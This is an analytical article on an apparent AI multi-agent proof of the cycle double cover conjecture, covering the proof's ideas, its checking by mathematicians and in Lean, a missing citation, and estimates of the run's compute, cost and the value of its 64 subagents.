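Hušek and Šámal show that the system can also have no solution. In a planar bridgeless cubic graph, it has a solution for every nowhere-zero flow, however many bits the vectors have. But every non-planar bridgeless cubic graph has a five-bit nowhere-zero flow for which the system has no solution, and if the graph is three-colourable, it also has a four-bit flow of this kind. With two bits, the system always has a solution, but the flow may not exist. Three is therefore the only number of bits for which the flow always exists and the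 system always has a solution.

### At most eight even subgraphs

The proof produces one even subgraph for each of the eight vectors, so every bridgeless graph has a double cover by at most eight even subgraphs. This includes graphs that aren't cubic, because an even subgraph has an even number of edges leaving each ring and so stays even when we shrink the ring to a vertex.

Graph theorists often use "cycle" to mean an even subgraph, and call this result an 8-cycle double cover. The cover can contain many more than eight cycles in the ordinary sense. A graph made of a hundred separate pieces, each with at least one edge, needs at least a hundred ordinary cycles, but eight even subgraphs are still enough. Some of the eight may be empty, as five are in the worked example.

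For cubic graphs, the method finds every double cover by eight even subgraphs. Hušek and Šámal show that each such cover, labelled with the eight vectors, comes from exactly one flow and one solution of its equations. We can recover the flow by adding the two labels on each edge. They use this correspondence to find that a cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2 + 2) labelled covers if it stays connected after any two vertices are removed.

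Eight may not be the smallest possible number. In the 1980s Myriam Preissmann and Uldis Celmins independently conjectured that five even subgraphs are always enough, and the Petersen graph shows that four are not. The five-subgraph conjecture was still open in September, according to *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (2026).

Hušek and Šámal turned the conjecture into a question about flows. To get a cover by five even subgraphs, we have to choose the flow so that the pairs use only five of the eight vectors. They showed that this is possible exactly when the flow has a certain extra parity property, but nobody has proved that every bridgeless cubic graph has such a flow. OpenAI's argument works for any nowhere-zero three-bit flow, so it doesn't help us choose one with this property.

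Ulyanov (2026) made partial progress in *Graph Puzzles III.1*, proving that five even subgraphs are enough for cubic graphs with a cycle that passes through at least one end of every edge. Ulyanov credits the proof essentially to GPT-5.6 Pro, after two rounds with a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of extra hints.

The five-subgraph conjecture is equivalent to the claim that four perfect matchings can cover all the edges of any bridgeless claw-free cubic graph. A perfect matching is a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once, and a graph is claw-free if, among any three neighbours of a vertex, at least two are adjacent. In *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings*, Zhou and Wang (2026) proved that five perfect matchings are always enough, and that four can always cover at least 299/315 of the edges, about 95%.

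### The prompt's list of errors

The published proof avoids all seven errors on the list:

| Error | How the proof avoids it |
|---|---|
| Covering an edge the wrong number of times | Each edge has exactly two different vectors in its pair |
| Closed walks that reuse an edge | In the cubic graph, each vector picks out two edges or none at every vertex, which leaves only cycles |
| Parallel edges | Each has its own equation, and two of them can form a cycle, as in the worked example |
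| Disconnected graphs | Each piece gets its own flow, and no later step needs the graph to be connected |
| Cutvertices | A walk that passes through one twice splits into cycles |
| Bridges that a reduction creates | Replacing vertices with rings creates none |
| Circular reasoning | The proof constructs the pairs from a flow, and the theorem that provides the flow doesn't depend on the conjecture |

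The errors about cutvertices and new bridges are mainly a risk in the reduction to cubic graphs, for which OpenAI's text relies on a citation to Jaeger. An auditor checking only the new argument would therefore have had little to check for either one.

The proof also passes the quick test of relying on the assumption that the graph is bridgeless, which it uses to get the flow. Kintali notes that the rest of the argument would work for any loopless cubic graph with a nowhere-zero three-bit flow.

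### The proof as evidence about the search

The finished proof follows a single line of argument, from the flow to the pairs to the equations, with no trace of the inductions, embeddings or other approaches that the prompt asked the agents to try. One subagent could have found the whole argument, or one could have found the reduction to pairs, another written down the equations, and a third proved that they have a solution. The root could have assigned the paper's lemmas separately, but a proof by one agent or mathematician would probably have the same divisions. Even if the root's original answer credited particular subagents, the write-up with Codex could have removed the credits.

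One phrase in OpenAI's prompt does closely match the proof. The prompt warns against calling an unproved "global compatibility statement" routine, and the claim that the equations always have a solution is such a statement.

OpenAI may have added the warning because agents in an earlier run had reached these equations and stopped there. As with the list of errors, this is conjecture, because the warning applies equally well to any other approach that makes a choice at each vertex. If it is right, the prompt contained a hint about where the difficulty lay, but not about how to overcome it.

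## How the proof was verified and what it takes from earlier work

OpenAI's paper gives the argument in about two pages, so mathematicians could check it quickly. They had reason to be careful, because, as Spencer noted in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, several earlier attempts on the conjecture had looked promising before someone found a gap. Carmesin declared the proof correct, citing as evidence that graph theorists had rewritten the whole argument in their own terms and that several people had checked it in Lean.

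### Rewriting the proof

Geelen wrote notes, dated 20 July, to understand the proof. They are better evidence than a paraphrase would be because their last step differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI's proof ends by counting the nonzero testers at every vertex. Geelen chooses the offsets more symmetrically, so that the three edges at a vertex all contribute the same bit there.

A vertex is white if this bit is 0 and black if it is 1. The right-hand side for an edge contributes 1 exactly when the edge joins a white vertex to a black one, and every such edge has a nonzero tester. An even number of edges with nonzero testers meet at each white vertex. Adding these numbers over all the white vertices counts each white–white edge with a nonzero tester twice and each white–black edge once. The total is even, so the number of white–black edges is even, and the right-hand sides add up to 0.

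Oum wrote an exposition for advanced undergraduates that proves everything except two standard theorems, Fleischner's lemma and the theorem on packing spanning trees. It avoids dual vector spaces and treats the three edges at a vertex alike. Oum used GPT-5.6 for parts of the revision, so the model had some influence on this check too. Hušek and Šámal derived the same equations a third way, by drawing the graph on a surface, so an error in OpenAI's paper would have had to go unnoticed in all three versions.

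Kintali wrote up a proof with Codex in the same week as OpenAI's announcement. Kintali supplied a four-stage strategy and some graph theory, then had Codex work through examples, fill gaps and recheck each section. Kintali's paper is useful as a check because it spells out steps that OpenAI's paper covers only with citations. It's less clear whether the proof was discovered independently. Both papers use the same equations, single out one edge at each vertex in the same way, and share much of their notation. Kintali compares the two proofs in the acknowledgements but doesn't say whether Codex could have seen OpenAI's. The proofs could also be similar because they were produced with related models.

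No refereed journal had published the proof when Hušek and Šámal wrote about it in July, but a referee would have little to add to the checking these readers had already done.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Carmesin mentions three Lean versions. Krystal Guo formalised the core argument, Carmesin produced another version with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur, and OpenAI published its own. Spencer's reading list includes OpenAI's public repository, where anyone can download and run the code.

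To use Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. An agent can't get a hard step past the kernel by calling it routine. It can leave a placeholder for a missing step, but Lean keeps track of placeholders.

Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, listed three checks that people commonly make on long AI-written proofs. The checks confirm that Lean accepts the files, that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that it passes lean4checker, a separate tool that rechecks the compiled proof with Lean's kernel. The axiom check would show, for example, whether someone had added the flow theorem as an axiom instead of proving it.

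Rute noted that these checks leave open whether the AI exploited a bug in Lean and whether the formal statement is the right one. A bug is unlikely to matter here, since people can follow the same argument on paper. The statement needs more attention, because Lean doesn't check that the formal definitions of "cycle" and "bridgeless" match what mathematicians mean by those words. A reader has to look at the definitions and confirm that the theorem is the cycle double cover conjecture.

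Errors in the definitions that make the theorem too strong tend to be easy to notice. For example, if all the cycles in a cover had to be different, the bowtie would be a counterexample, and Lean would never accept a proof. Errors that make the theorem too weak are more dangerous because Lean would still accept a proof. The theorem would be trivial if a cycle could go out along an edge and back along the same edge, or if no graph counted as bridgeless.

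Some differences are harmless, but showing this takes an argument. If a Lean version covered only simple graphs, which have no loops or parallel edges, we could still deduce the result for loopless multigraphs by placing a new vertex in the middle of every edge. This makes the graph simple and creates no bridges, and each cycle in the new graph comes from a cycle in the old one. For instance, two parallel edges become a cycle of length four.

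Checking the proof this way leaves a reader far less to check than following every step, and people who formalise a theorem separately are less likely to make the same mistake in its statement. Guo's version may leave more to the reader than the others. If the core argument starts from a flow on a cubic graph, the reader must still trust the reduction to cubic graphs and the theorem that provides the flow, but both have been standard for decades.

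### Seven subgraphs that cover every edge four times

Thomas Bloom accepted the proof within days and called it "very nice". In comments quoted by The Decoder, he described it as "short, elementary" and said someone could have found it in the 1980s. Noga Alon told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short. Bloom traced the proof's core ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger, which OpenAI doesn't cite.

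Their theorem starts from the same kind of flow. Let C₁ be the set of edges whose three-bit flow value has a 1 in the first position, and define C₂ and C₃ similarly for the second and third positions. Each is an even subgraph. If we choose one or more of these sets and keep the edges that lie in an odd number of the chosen sets, we also get an even subgraph. There are seven ways to choose. The table shows which of the seven subgraphs contain an edge with a given flow value.

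| Sets combined | Flow value 100 | Flow value 110 | Flow value 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C₂ | No | Yes | Yes |
| C₃ | No | No | Yes |
| C₁ and C₂ | Yes | No | No |
| C₁ and C₃ | Yes | Yes | No |
| C₂ and C₃ | No | Yes | No |
| C₁, C₂ and C₃ | Yes | No | Yes |

Every column has four yeses, and the same is true of the other four flow values. If an edge lies in C₁, we can pair up the eight possible choices of sets, including the choice of no sets, so that the two choices in each pair differ only in whether they include C₁. Adding C₁ changes whether the combination contains the edge, so exactly one combination in each of the four pairs contains it. The empty choice contains no edges, so these four combinations are all among the seven subgraphs. The same argument works for C₂ and C₃, and every edge lies in at least one of the three sets because the flow has no zeros. The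 seven subgraphs therefore cover every edge exactly four times.

In 1992 Genghua Fan used Seymour's stronger flow theorem to find ten even subgraphs that together cover every edge six times. By combining copies of this cover and the fourfold cover, we can cover every edge any even number of times from four upwards. An odd number is impossible in a cubic graph. Each even subgraph uses zero or two of the three edges at a vertex, so the total number of times those edges are covered must be even, but three times an odd number is odd. For cubic graphs, the only case left was therefore covering every edge exactly twice.

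### What the 2026 proof adds

On the graphs that matter, you can't get a double cover by using only some of the seven subgraphs, even with repeats. Each subgraph contains the edges with four of the seven possible flow values, so a list of N subgraphs covers 4N flow values, counting repeats. Covering each of the seven values exactly twice would require 4N = 14, which is impossible because 14 isn't a multiple of 4.

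The count assumes that all seven flow values occur, which is always true in a cubic graph whose edges can't be three-coloured. If some value p never occurred, we could treat any two vectors that differ by p as the same. This would leave four vectors and give a nowhere-zero flow with two bits, which is a three-colouring of the edges.

The 1983 method fails here because it uses only an edge's flow value to determine which subgraphs contain that edge. In OpenAI's proof, the pair of subgraphs containing an edge also depends on the shifts at its ends, so two edges with the same flow value can get different pairs. This extra freedom makes a double cover possible, but both ends of each edge must give the same pair. The main new contribution is the proof that this can always be achieved.

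Hušek and Šámal emphasise a different precursor, Tutte's 1949 work, in which the equations for the shifts have zeros on the right-hand side. The two accounts are compatible. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger turned a three-bit flow on any bridgeless graph into a cover that uses each edge four times. Tutte's version covered each edge twice, but only in three-colourable graphs.

Other mathematicians had tried to derive double covers from flows. Kintali mentions work by Cun-Quan Zhang in 1996 on flows with values from −3 to 3, and a 2009 paper by Dezheng Xie and Zhang that needed pairs of flows that met extra conditions. The general approach was therefore well known, which makes it more surprising that nobody found the last step. Andrew Sutherland suggested to Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students may spend less time on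 it.

### The missing citation

Bloom assumed that the earlier work greatly influenced the proof, and called it "a shame" that OpenAI didn't mention that work. A reader of OpenAI's paper might think the model had invented the whole strategy. Bloom said AI-generated papers often use ideas from the literature without proper citation.

The criticism is fair, because OpenAI doesn't mention that people had already used the flow to cover every edge the same number of times. The omission doesn't leave a gap in the proof, though, since the proof uses the flow and never the 1983 theorem. For the flow, OpenAI cites a 1976 paper by Jaeger and a thesis by Kilpatrick. It also cites Jaeger's 1985 survey of the conjecture and explains that the pairs generalise a three-colouring, which gives a reader some idea of where the method came from.

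The Decoder's article includes no reply from OpenAI. A similar complaint about the company's August results also went unanswered for at least 13 days. *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026) examined a new bound on how densely equal spheres can be packed. OpenAI presented one technique as the work's first innovation, but it had featured prominently in a paper ten years earlier that OpenAI didn't cite. Miller tried to contact the company and had received no response by 16 August.

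Miller's example is more serious than Bloom's because OpenAI described a specific known technique as new. Miller suggested that either OpenAI was careless or its model had learned the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right sources. For the conjecture, the write-up with Codex could also have omitted a reference that the original answer contained.

### Did the agents read the earlier work?

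Bloom doubted that the model found the approach on its own, because it usually starts by searching for papers related to a problem and reading them. The experiment by Jenne and colleagues supports this description, since Sol searched heavily when it had web access.

The search rules in OpenAI's prompt probably allowed agents to read Jaeger's survey or look up the 1983 theorem as background, as long as they weren't looking for a solution to the conjecture. So the agents could have read the work Bloom has in mind without breaking these rules. OpenAI has not published a log of their searches.

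The model could have learned the earlier ideas in training, so even a log with no searches wouldn't show that it worked without them. A resemblance between the proofs isn't strong evidence of copying, because combining the three even subgraphs is an obvious step once an agent has a three-bit flow, and the 1983 result takes only a few lines. The agents might have rediscovered that result within minutes or done without it. OpenAI should have cited the paper regardless, since authors are expected to credit closely related work even if they didn't use it.

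### Results that followed

Some results followed at once because earlier mathematicians had proved them on the assumption that the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture was true. Oum gives the example of Adrian Bondy's conjecture that a cubic graph with n vertices has a double cover with at most n/2 cycles. Bondy's conjecture applies to simple graphs that stay connected after losing any single vertex, except the graph with four vertices in which every pair is joined. That graph has six edges, so a double cover needs a total length of 12, but two cycles in it have a total length of at most 8. In 1994 Hong-Jian Lai, Xingxing Yu and Cun-Quan Zhang proved that any other graph of this kind has such a small cover if it has a double cover. OpenAI's theorem shows that all these graphs have double covers, so Bondy's conjecture follows.

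Hušek and Šámal used the equations to count double covers, treating covers with the same cycles as one cover, however the cycles are labelled. They proved that a three-colourable cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) double covers if removing any one vertex leaves it connected. For a flow with two bits, the equations have 2^(n/2 + 1) solutions. These come in groups of four that give the same cycles, because adding the same two-bit vector to every shift doesn't change the cycles, and there are four such vectors. The cube has 8 vertices, so it has at least eight double covers, one of which consists of its six faces.

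Double covers are harder to count in graphs that can't be three-coloured, because the three-bit method can produce the same cycles from many different flows. To limit the repeats, Hušek and Šámal considered graphs whose shortest cycle has at least 16 edges. A double cover has total length 3n, so it contains at most 3n/16 cycles. If we label the cycles one at a time in a suitable order, each new cycle meets two that already have different labels, which leaves at most six of the eight labels for it. The same cycles therefore appear in at most about 6^(3n/16), or 2^(0.485n), labelled covers. Since there are at least 2^(n/2) labelled covers, there are at least about 2^(0.015n) different covers, which is still exponential growth. Hušek and Šámal conjecture that the bound for three-colourable graphs holds for all cubic graphs of this connectivity.

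### Conjectures that remain open

It is still unknown whether five even subgraphs are always enough. Zhou and Wang treated the question as open in October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results that OpenAI released that month, has 37 groups of combinatorics papers. One concerns a conjecture by Erdős and Gallai about decomposing graphs into cycles, but no title mentions double covers. This is weak evidence that the question is still open, since a paper's title may not mention everything it proves.

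Dan Archdeacon and Jaeger made the stronger conjecture that every bridgeless graph has an orientable double cover by five even subgraphs. A double cover is orientable if its subgraphs can be given directions so that every edge is used once in each direction. For example, the faces of the cube form an orientable double cover if we go round each face anticlockwise as seen from outside.

This would also prove Tutte's 5-flow conjecture, which states that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow with values in the integers modulo 5. To get the flow, we number the subgraphs from 0 to 4 and choose a direction for every edge. If subgraph i uses an edge forwards and subgraph j uses it backwards, the edge gets the value i − j, which is never 0 because i and j are different. The values balance at every vertex because each directed subgraph enters a vertex as often as it leaves.

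OpenAI's proof doesn't control the directions. In Hušek and Šámal's version, the bits ε determine how the pieces of surface join along each edge, and so whether the whole surface is orientable. The proof shows that some choice of bits works, but it doesn't show that we can choose them to make the surface orientable.

The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture is closer to the 1983 theorem. If it is true, every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together contain each edge exactly twice. The edges outside a perfect matching form an even subgraph, so the conjecture is equivalent to saying that six even subgraphs can cover every edge four times, where Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger needed seven.

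## What "under an hour" measures

The hour in Ethan Knight's announcement is wall-clock time, which runs from the start of a job to the end, no matter how many agents work on it. Total compute is the combined work of all the agents, measured in agent-hours, tokens or dollars. OpenAI hasn't published the run's total compute, but we can put an upper limit on the agent-hours and make a rough guess at the tokens and dollars.

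If the run kept to the prompt's limit of 64 concurrent agents and took under an hour, it used under 64 agent-hours, or about 2.7 days of one agent working alone. If the limit didn't include the root agent, the figure is still about 2.7 days.

The run may have used far less, because the root didn't have to fill all 64 places and agents spend some time waiting. For example, OpenAI offers developers two ways to connect to its multi-agent software. In the slower one, an agent that needs a result from the developer's program gets it only after every other active agent has finished or paused. If 63 agents pause after one minute and the last one runs for ten, the 63 spend a total of more than nine agent-hours waiting.

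OpenAI was prepared to use more agent time. It told the root agent to work for at least eight hours before giving up. If 64 agents worked for eight hours, they would use 512 agent-hours, about three weeks of one agent's time.

### What the run may have cost

The dollar cost of an agent-hour depends on how fast the agents generate tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one agent generates 180,000 tokens in an hour and 64 agents generate about 11.5 million. Sol's list price at launch was $30 per million output tokens, so those 11.5 million tokens would cost about $346.

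The 50 is an assumption, but two later figures give some idea of the real speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) describes a service that runs Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. By October, independent testing had measured 102 tokens a second for Sol at its max reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*.

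| Tokens a second | Basis | Output of 64 agents in an hour | Cost at $30 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Assumption | 11.5 million | $346 |
| 54 | Implied by OpenAI | 12.4 million | $373 |
| 102 | Measured after the run | 23.5 million | $705 |
| 750 | Ultrafast, at most | 172.8 million | $5,184 |

The measured speed is probably the best guide to what a customer gets, but OpenAI doesn't have to run its own research at that speed. For one benchmark in its launch announcement, it used an internal test version of its API that was faster than the public one. The last row is an extreme case, since nothing suggests that the July run used the Ultrafast hardware.

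These figures leave out input tokens. Each time an agent resumes after using a tool, the model processes the agent's context again, and OpenAI charges for that too. At launch, input cost $5 per million tokens, with a 90% discount for text the model had processed recently. An agent with 50,000 tokens of context that uses a tool 40 times takes in 2 million tokens, which costs about $1 at the discounted price. An hour of writing at 50 tokens a second costs $5.40, so input adds less than a fifth to this agent's cost.

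Rereading adds much more to the cost when agents have long contexts and use tools constantly. Konrad's *Cost Rollup* breaks down the bill for a run with an orchestrator and 58 workers, at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents wrote 10.6 million tokens, close to the first estimate for the conjecture run, but this was only 20.5% of the $3,879 total. They also reread more than a billion stored tokens, about 100 for every token they wrote. Rereading accounted for 41% of the bill, and storing the text for reuse accounted for most of the rest.

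At Sol's launch prices, the same token counts would cost about $1,170, or 3.7 times the cost of the output alone. If the conjecture run had the same mix of tokens, the estimate would rise from $346 to about $1,275 at 50 tokens a second, and from $705 to about $2,600 at 102. Agents looking for a proof probably reread less, because they can reason for long stretches without using a tool. So if all 64 agents were busy for the whole hour at normal speeds, the bill was probably between a few hundred dollars and $3,000. OpenAI reported a similar cost for its August results, under $2,000 per problem (Willison, 2026).

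A long run by a single agent gives a rough check on these estimates. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) had an earlier OpenAI model build a design tool from scratch. The model worked for about 25 hours without interruption and used about 13 million tokens. At that rate, 64 agents would use 33 million tokens in an hour, more than either of the normal-speed estimates, but Choi's total may include input tokens.

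Repeating the run would cost less now. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists a promotional price of $20 per million output tokens until at least 21 November, so 11.5 million tokens would cost $230.

### Why 64 agents aren't 64 times faster

Suppose a job would take one agent ten hours, and one of those hours consists of steps that each depend on the one before. If 64 agents share the other nine hours equally, they finish that part in about eight minutes, but the sequential part still takes an hour. The whole job takes about 68 minutes, which is only about 8.8 times faster than one agent. With unlimited agents, it would still take an hour.

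In general, if a share s of the work is sequential, N agents can speed it up by at most

> 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up for different values of s.

| Sequential share of the work | 4 agents | 64 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 39 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
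| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the conjecture run, the sequential work would include setting the first tasks, following the successful approach from its first idea to its last step, and auditing the finished proof. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the total work this was. If it was 10%, most agents were idle for most of the hour, and the run contained at most about 8.8 agent-hours of work. One agent could then have done it in under nine hours, rather than the 2.7 days needed if all 64 agents had been busy for the full hour. The output would also have cost much less, about $47 at 50 tokens a second.

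A proof search, though, can end as soon as one agent succeeds, so the total amount of work isn't fixed. If an agent is equally likely to find the right idea at any moment, takes 4.5 hours on average to find it, and then needs 30 minutes to turn it into a proof, one agent takes five hours on average. If 64 agents search independently, the first of them finds the idea after about four minutes on average and finishes the proof after about 34 minutes. The speedup is again 8.8 times, because the half hour of writing is a tenth of the original five hours.

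The gain is less than 64-fold if the agents tend to have the same ideas. But it could also be more than 64-fold, because a single agent may get stuck on a hopeless approach, while a group would still finish if one of its agents were on a better one.

Coordination also takes work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Larger teams used more per agent because coordination took more tokens than sharing the work saved. Agents building one application have to make their parts fit together, so they probably need more coordination than agents trying separate proofs.

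### One agent against ultra

OpenAI compared ultra with a single agent on three benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the single agent's failure rate ultra eliminated.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Ultra | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complex command-line work | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
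| SEC-Bench Pro | Demonstrating security flaws in complex software | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The ultra scores come from runs with four agents. OpenAI's charts also include 16-agent settings for BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. The company says adding agents gave better results in less time on all three benchmarks.

The charts plot scores against latency, the wait for an answer. OpenAI counted only the root agent's latency but added up tokens and cost across all agents. This makes ultra look more efficient than it is, because four agents can use up to four times as many tokens as one agent in the same time. OpenAI also simulated latency and cost from its models' behaviour in normal use, and warned that real results may differ substantially. It assumed fast API speeds for latency and regular prices for cost, so a customer might not get the charted speed at the charted price.

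The gains are small compared with what four independent attempts could achieve in theory. If an agent had a 71.2% chance of solving each SEC-Bench Pro task, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 99.3% of the time. Ultra scored 74.3%. This isn't a direct test, because Ultra may divide a task among its agents instead of repeating it. Still, it looks as though some tasks are too hard for Sol and extra agents don't help much with them.

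It's hard to tell whether an open problem would resemble those tasks. A benchmark score averages results on tasks that people know how to solve, and an agent can often check its progress by running a command or finding a page. The cycle double cover conjecture had no known proof, and agents had no similar way to check a half-finished one, so adding more agents could easily have produced only more failed attempts.

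On the other hand, extra attempts help most when success is unlikely but possible. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a 2% chance of success, using 64 independent agents raised the chance that at least one would succeed to 73%. Sol already solved about 90% of the tasks on two of the benchmarks, which left little room for improvement. A gain of two or three points on a benchmark could therefore greatly understate the value of more agents on a hard problem.

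None of the three benchmarks tests mathematics. OpenAI's announcement includes scores for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but none for ultra. The conjecture run also had up to four times as many agents as the largest setting in the charts.

### Comparisons at equal total compute

To test whether a team of agents uses compute better than a single agent, we have to give both the same total amount, as several studies in 2025 and 2026 did. These studies mostly compared accuracy, so a team that matched a single agent's accuracy in a quarter of the time would count as a tie.

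*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent and the teams had the same budget of thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. With 1,000 tokens, one agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best kind of team averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed to 42.6% versus 42.3%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning.

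Tran and Kiela argue, on theoretical grounds, that an agent's message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. A single agent that used the full context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team that passed messages. But real models don't use their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked in steps did better than one agent.

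This argument has little bearing on the conjecture. The definitions in the prompt already determine which arguments are valid proofs, so the agents didn't lack information. They had to do enough computation to find a proof, which the inequality doesn't cover. The conjecture run may also have used a thousand times as many tokens as the largest budget in the study, and the gap was already narrowing at the top of the study's range.

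*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which agents use tools and respond to what they find. The study matched tools, prompts and compute across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising the agents. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent in relative terms. On planning in a game, where each step limits the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent.

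Extra agents tended to lower performance when one agent could already solve more than 45% of the tasks. Ultra raised scores that were already far above 45%, but it also used more tokens. One agent's chance of solving an open problem is probably well below 45%, so this pattern slightly favours using a team. It's only a tendency, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance.

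Kim and colleagues also found that, compared with a single agent, teams amplified errors 17.2 times when they combined their results unchecked and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. The conjecture prompt gives the root a similar checking role, but the root has to read the reports to check them. If 64 subagents each return 5,000 tokens, one round fills 320,000 tokens, almost a third of Sol's context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, links such overload to cases where adding agents on a fixed budget makes results worse.

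The study closest to proof search is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, in which Yao (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write programs and prove in Lean that they met their specifications. The model could make up to 50 calls on each of 423 tasks, either as one agent or as a parent agent directing subagents. One agent solved 95.0% of the tasks, and the best version with subagents solved 88.2%. On the 62 hardest tasks, the rates were 87.1% and 72.6%. Total compute was only roughly equal because the limit was on calls rather than tokens.

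The first version with subagents, which gave each one the current partial proof but none of the earlier agents' history, solved 67.8% of the tasks. In the first round, its subagents searched Lean's mathematical library more than 11 times per submitted proof, compared with about five for the single agent, because each subagent had to repeat background searches. When the parent could resume earlier subagents, the score at first fell slightly to 66.4%. It rose to 81.8% after a redesign gave the parent the subagents' full histories to build on, and to 88.2% when new subagents could also start from those histories.

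Yao concluded that starting new subagents helps when the hard part is choosing between approaches, but hurts when one approach needs long, uninterrupted work. On the hardest tasks, the subagents were ahead until both systems had used about 120,000 tokens per task, when the single agent overtook them. A search for a new proof may depend more on choosing the right approach than these tasks did. But OpenAI's prompt required keeping the agents independent, so dozens of them could each have spent part of the hour looking up the same theorems about flows.

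## Whether the 64 subagents explain the success

It is tempting to assume that the conjecture run needed its 64 subagents, and to treat the result as a demonstration of what inference-time compute can do. Spelled out, that argument has four premises:

1. The run proved the conjecture.
2. It used 64 subagents.
3. With far fewer subagents, it would have failed or taken much longer.
4. The same is true of other open problems.

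The first two are established, although 64 may be the maximum the prompt allowed rather than the number of subagents used. OpenAI has published no direct evidence for the other two.

The success may also have depended on the total amount of compute rather than on the use of subagents. One agent working for 64 hours uses about as much compute as 64 agents working for one hour, so a single agent might have found the proof if it had run for longer.

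### Reruns with fewer agents

The obvious test is to give the same prompt to fewer agents. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun with fewer agents or with a different model. Ulyanov came closest by giving a similar prompt to GPT-5.6 Pro, but was working on the five-subgraph question and gave the model extra hints.

OpenAI has done this kind of test for another problem. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After checking the proof, the company published a chart of how often its models solved the problem with varying amounts of inference-time compute. A company blog post, MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?*, repeats an unconfirmed claim that an unreleased model succeeded in about 48%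 of single attempts. A similar chart for the cycle double cover conjecture, plotting success rate against the number of agents, would largely show whether the 64 subagents explain the success.

Outsiders could compare different numbers of agents themselves, since the prompt is public. Sol is the right model to use because it came out before the proof and so can't have learned it in training, as newer models may have. The tester would need to block web searches for the proof and run the prompt several times with, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents. Giving every team one hour would show what the extra agents added to this run. To see whether they added anything beyond the compute, the tester could also give a single agent 64 hours.

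Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of success in an hour and 64 agents have a 73% chance, as in the earlier example of independent attempts. Five runs of each would usually reveal the difference. An hour of 64 agents costs up to $3,000, so the five large runs would cost at most about $15,000. If one agent succeeded half the time, it would take more runs to reveal the difference, but even a few would show that 64 agents weren't necessary.

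Small tests can be hard to interpret. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports four ablations, which are tests that remove part of a system to see how much worse it does. In each, five agents running on Sol attempted the same ten tasks:

| Part removed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The structured record of proved facts (a plain notebook replaced it) | 8 |
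| The map of explored routes, and the agent that maintained it | 7 |
| The separate verifier (agents judged their own proofs) | 6 |
| Advice on strategy | 6 |

A difference of one or two tasks out of ten could easily be chance. The full system isn't a fair baseline, because it allocated its agents differently and used a different stopping rule. Every version had five agents, so the experiment can't show how many are needed.

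### Evidence from similar problems

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) is more helpful because it compared several ways of organising agents on 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, all using GPT-5.5 and the same external verifier. Agents in the design that used the fewest tokens discussed the problem without breaking it into parts, while those in the design that used the most also planned how to break it up. The table shows how many challenges had a proof accepted by the verifier in at least one run, and the average tokens used per challenge, estimated from a sample of ten.

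| Design | Runs | Challenges solved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion only | 1 | 60 (15.1%) | 12.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Discussion only | 5 | 84 (21.1%) | 60.5 million | 5.0 million |
| Discussion with planning | 1 | 72 (18.1%) | 60.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Discussion with planning | 5 | 101 (25.4%) | 302 million | 45 million |

Both designs solved more problems with more compute. But five runs of the low-compute design used about as many input tokens as one run of the high-compute design and little more than half as many output tokens, and they solved 12 more challenges. If the conjecture run was similar, the subagents were useful mainly as extra attempts, and the elaborate coordination helped less than further attempts would have.

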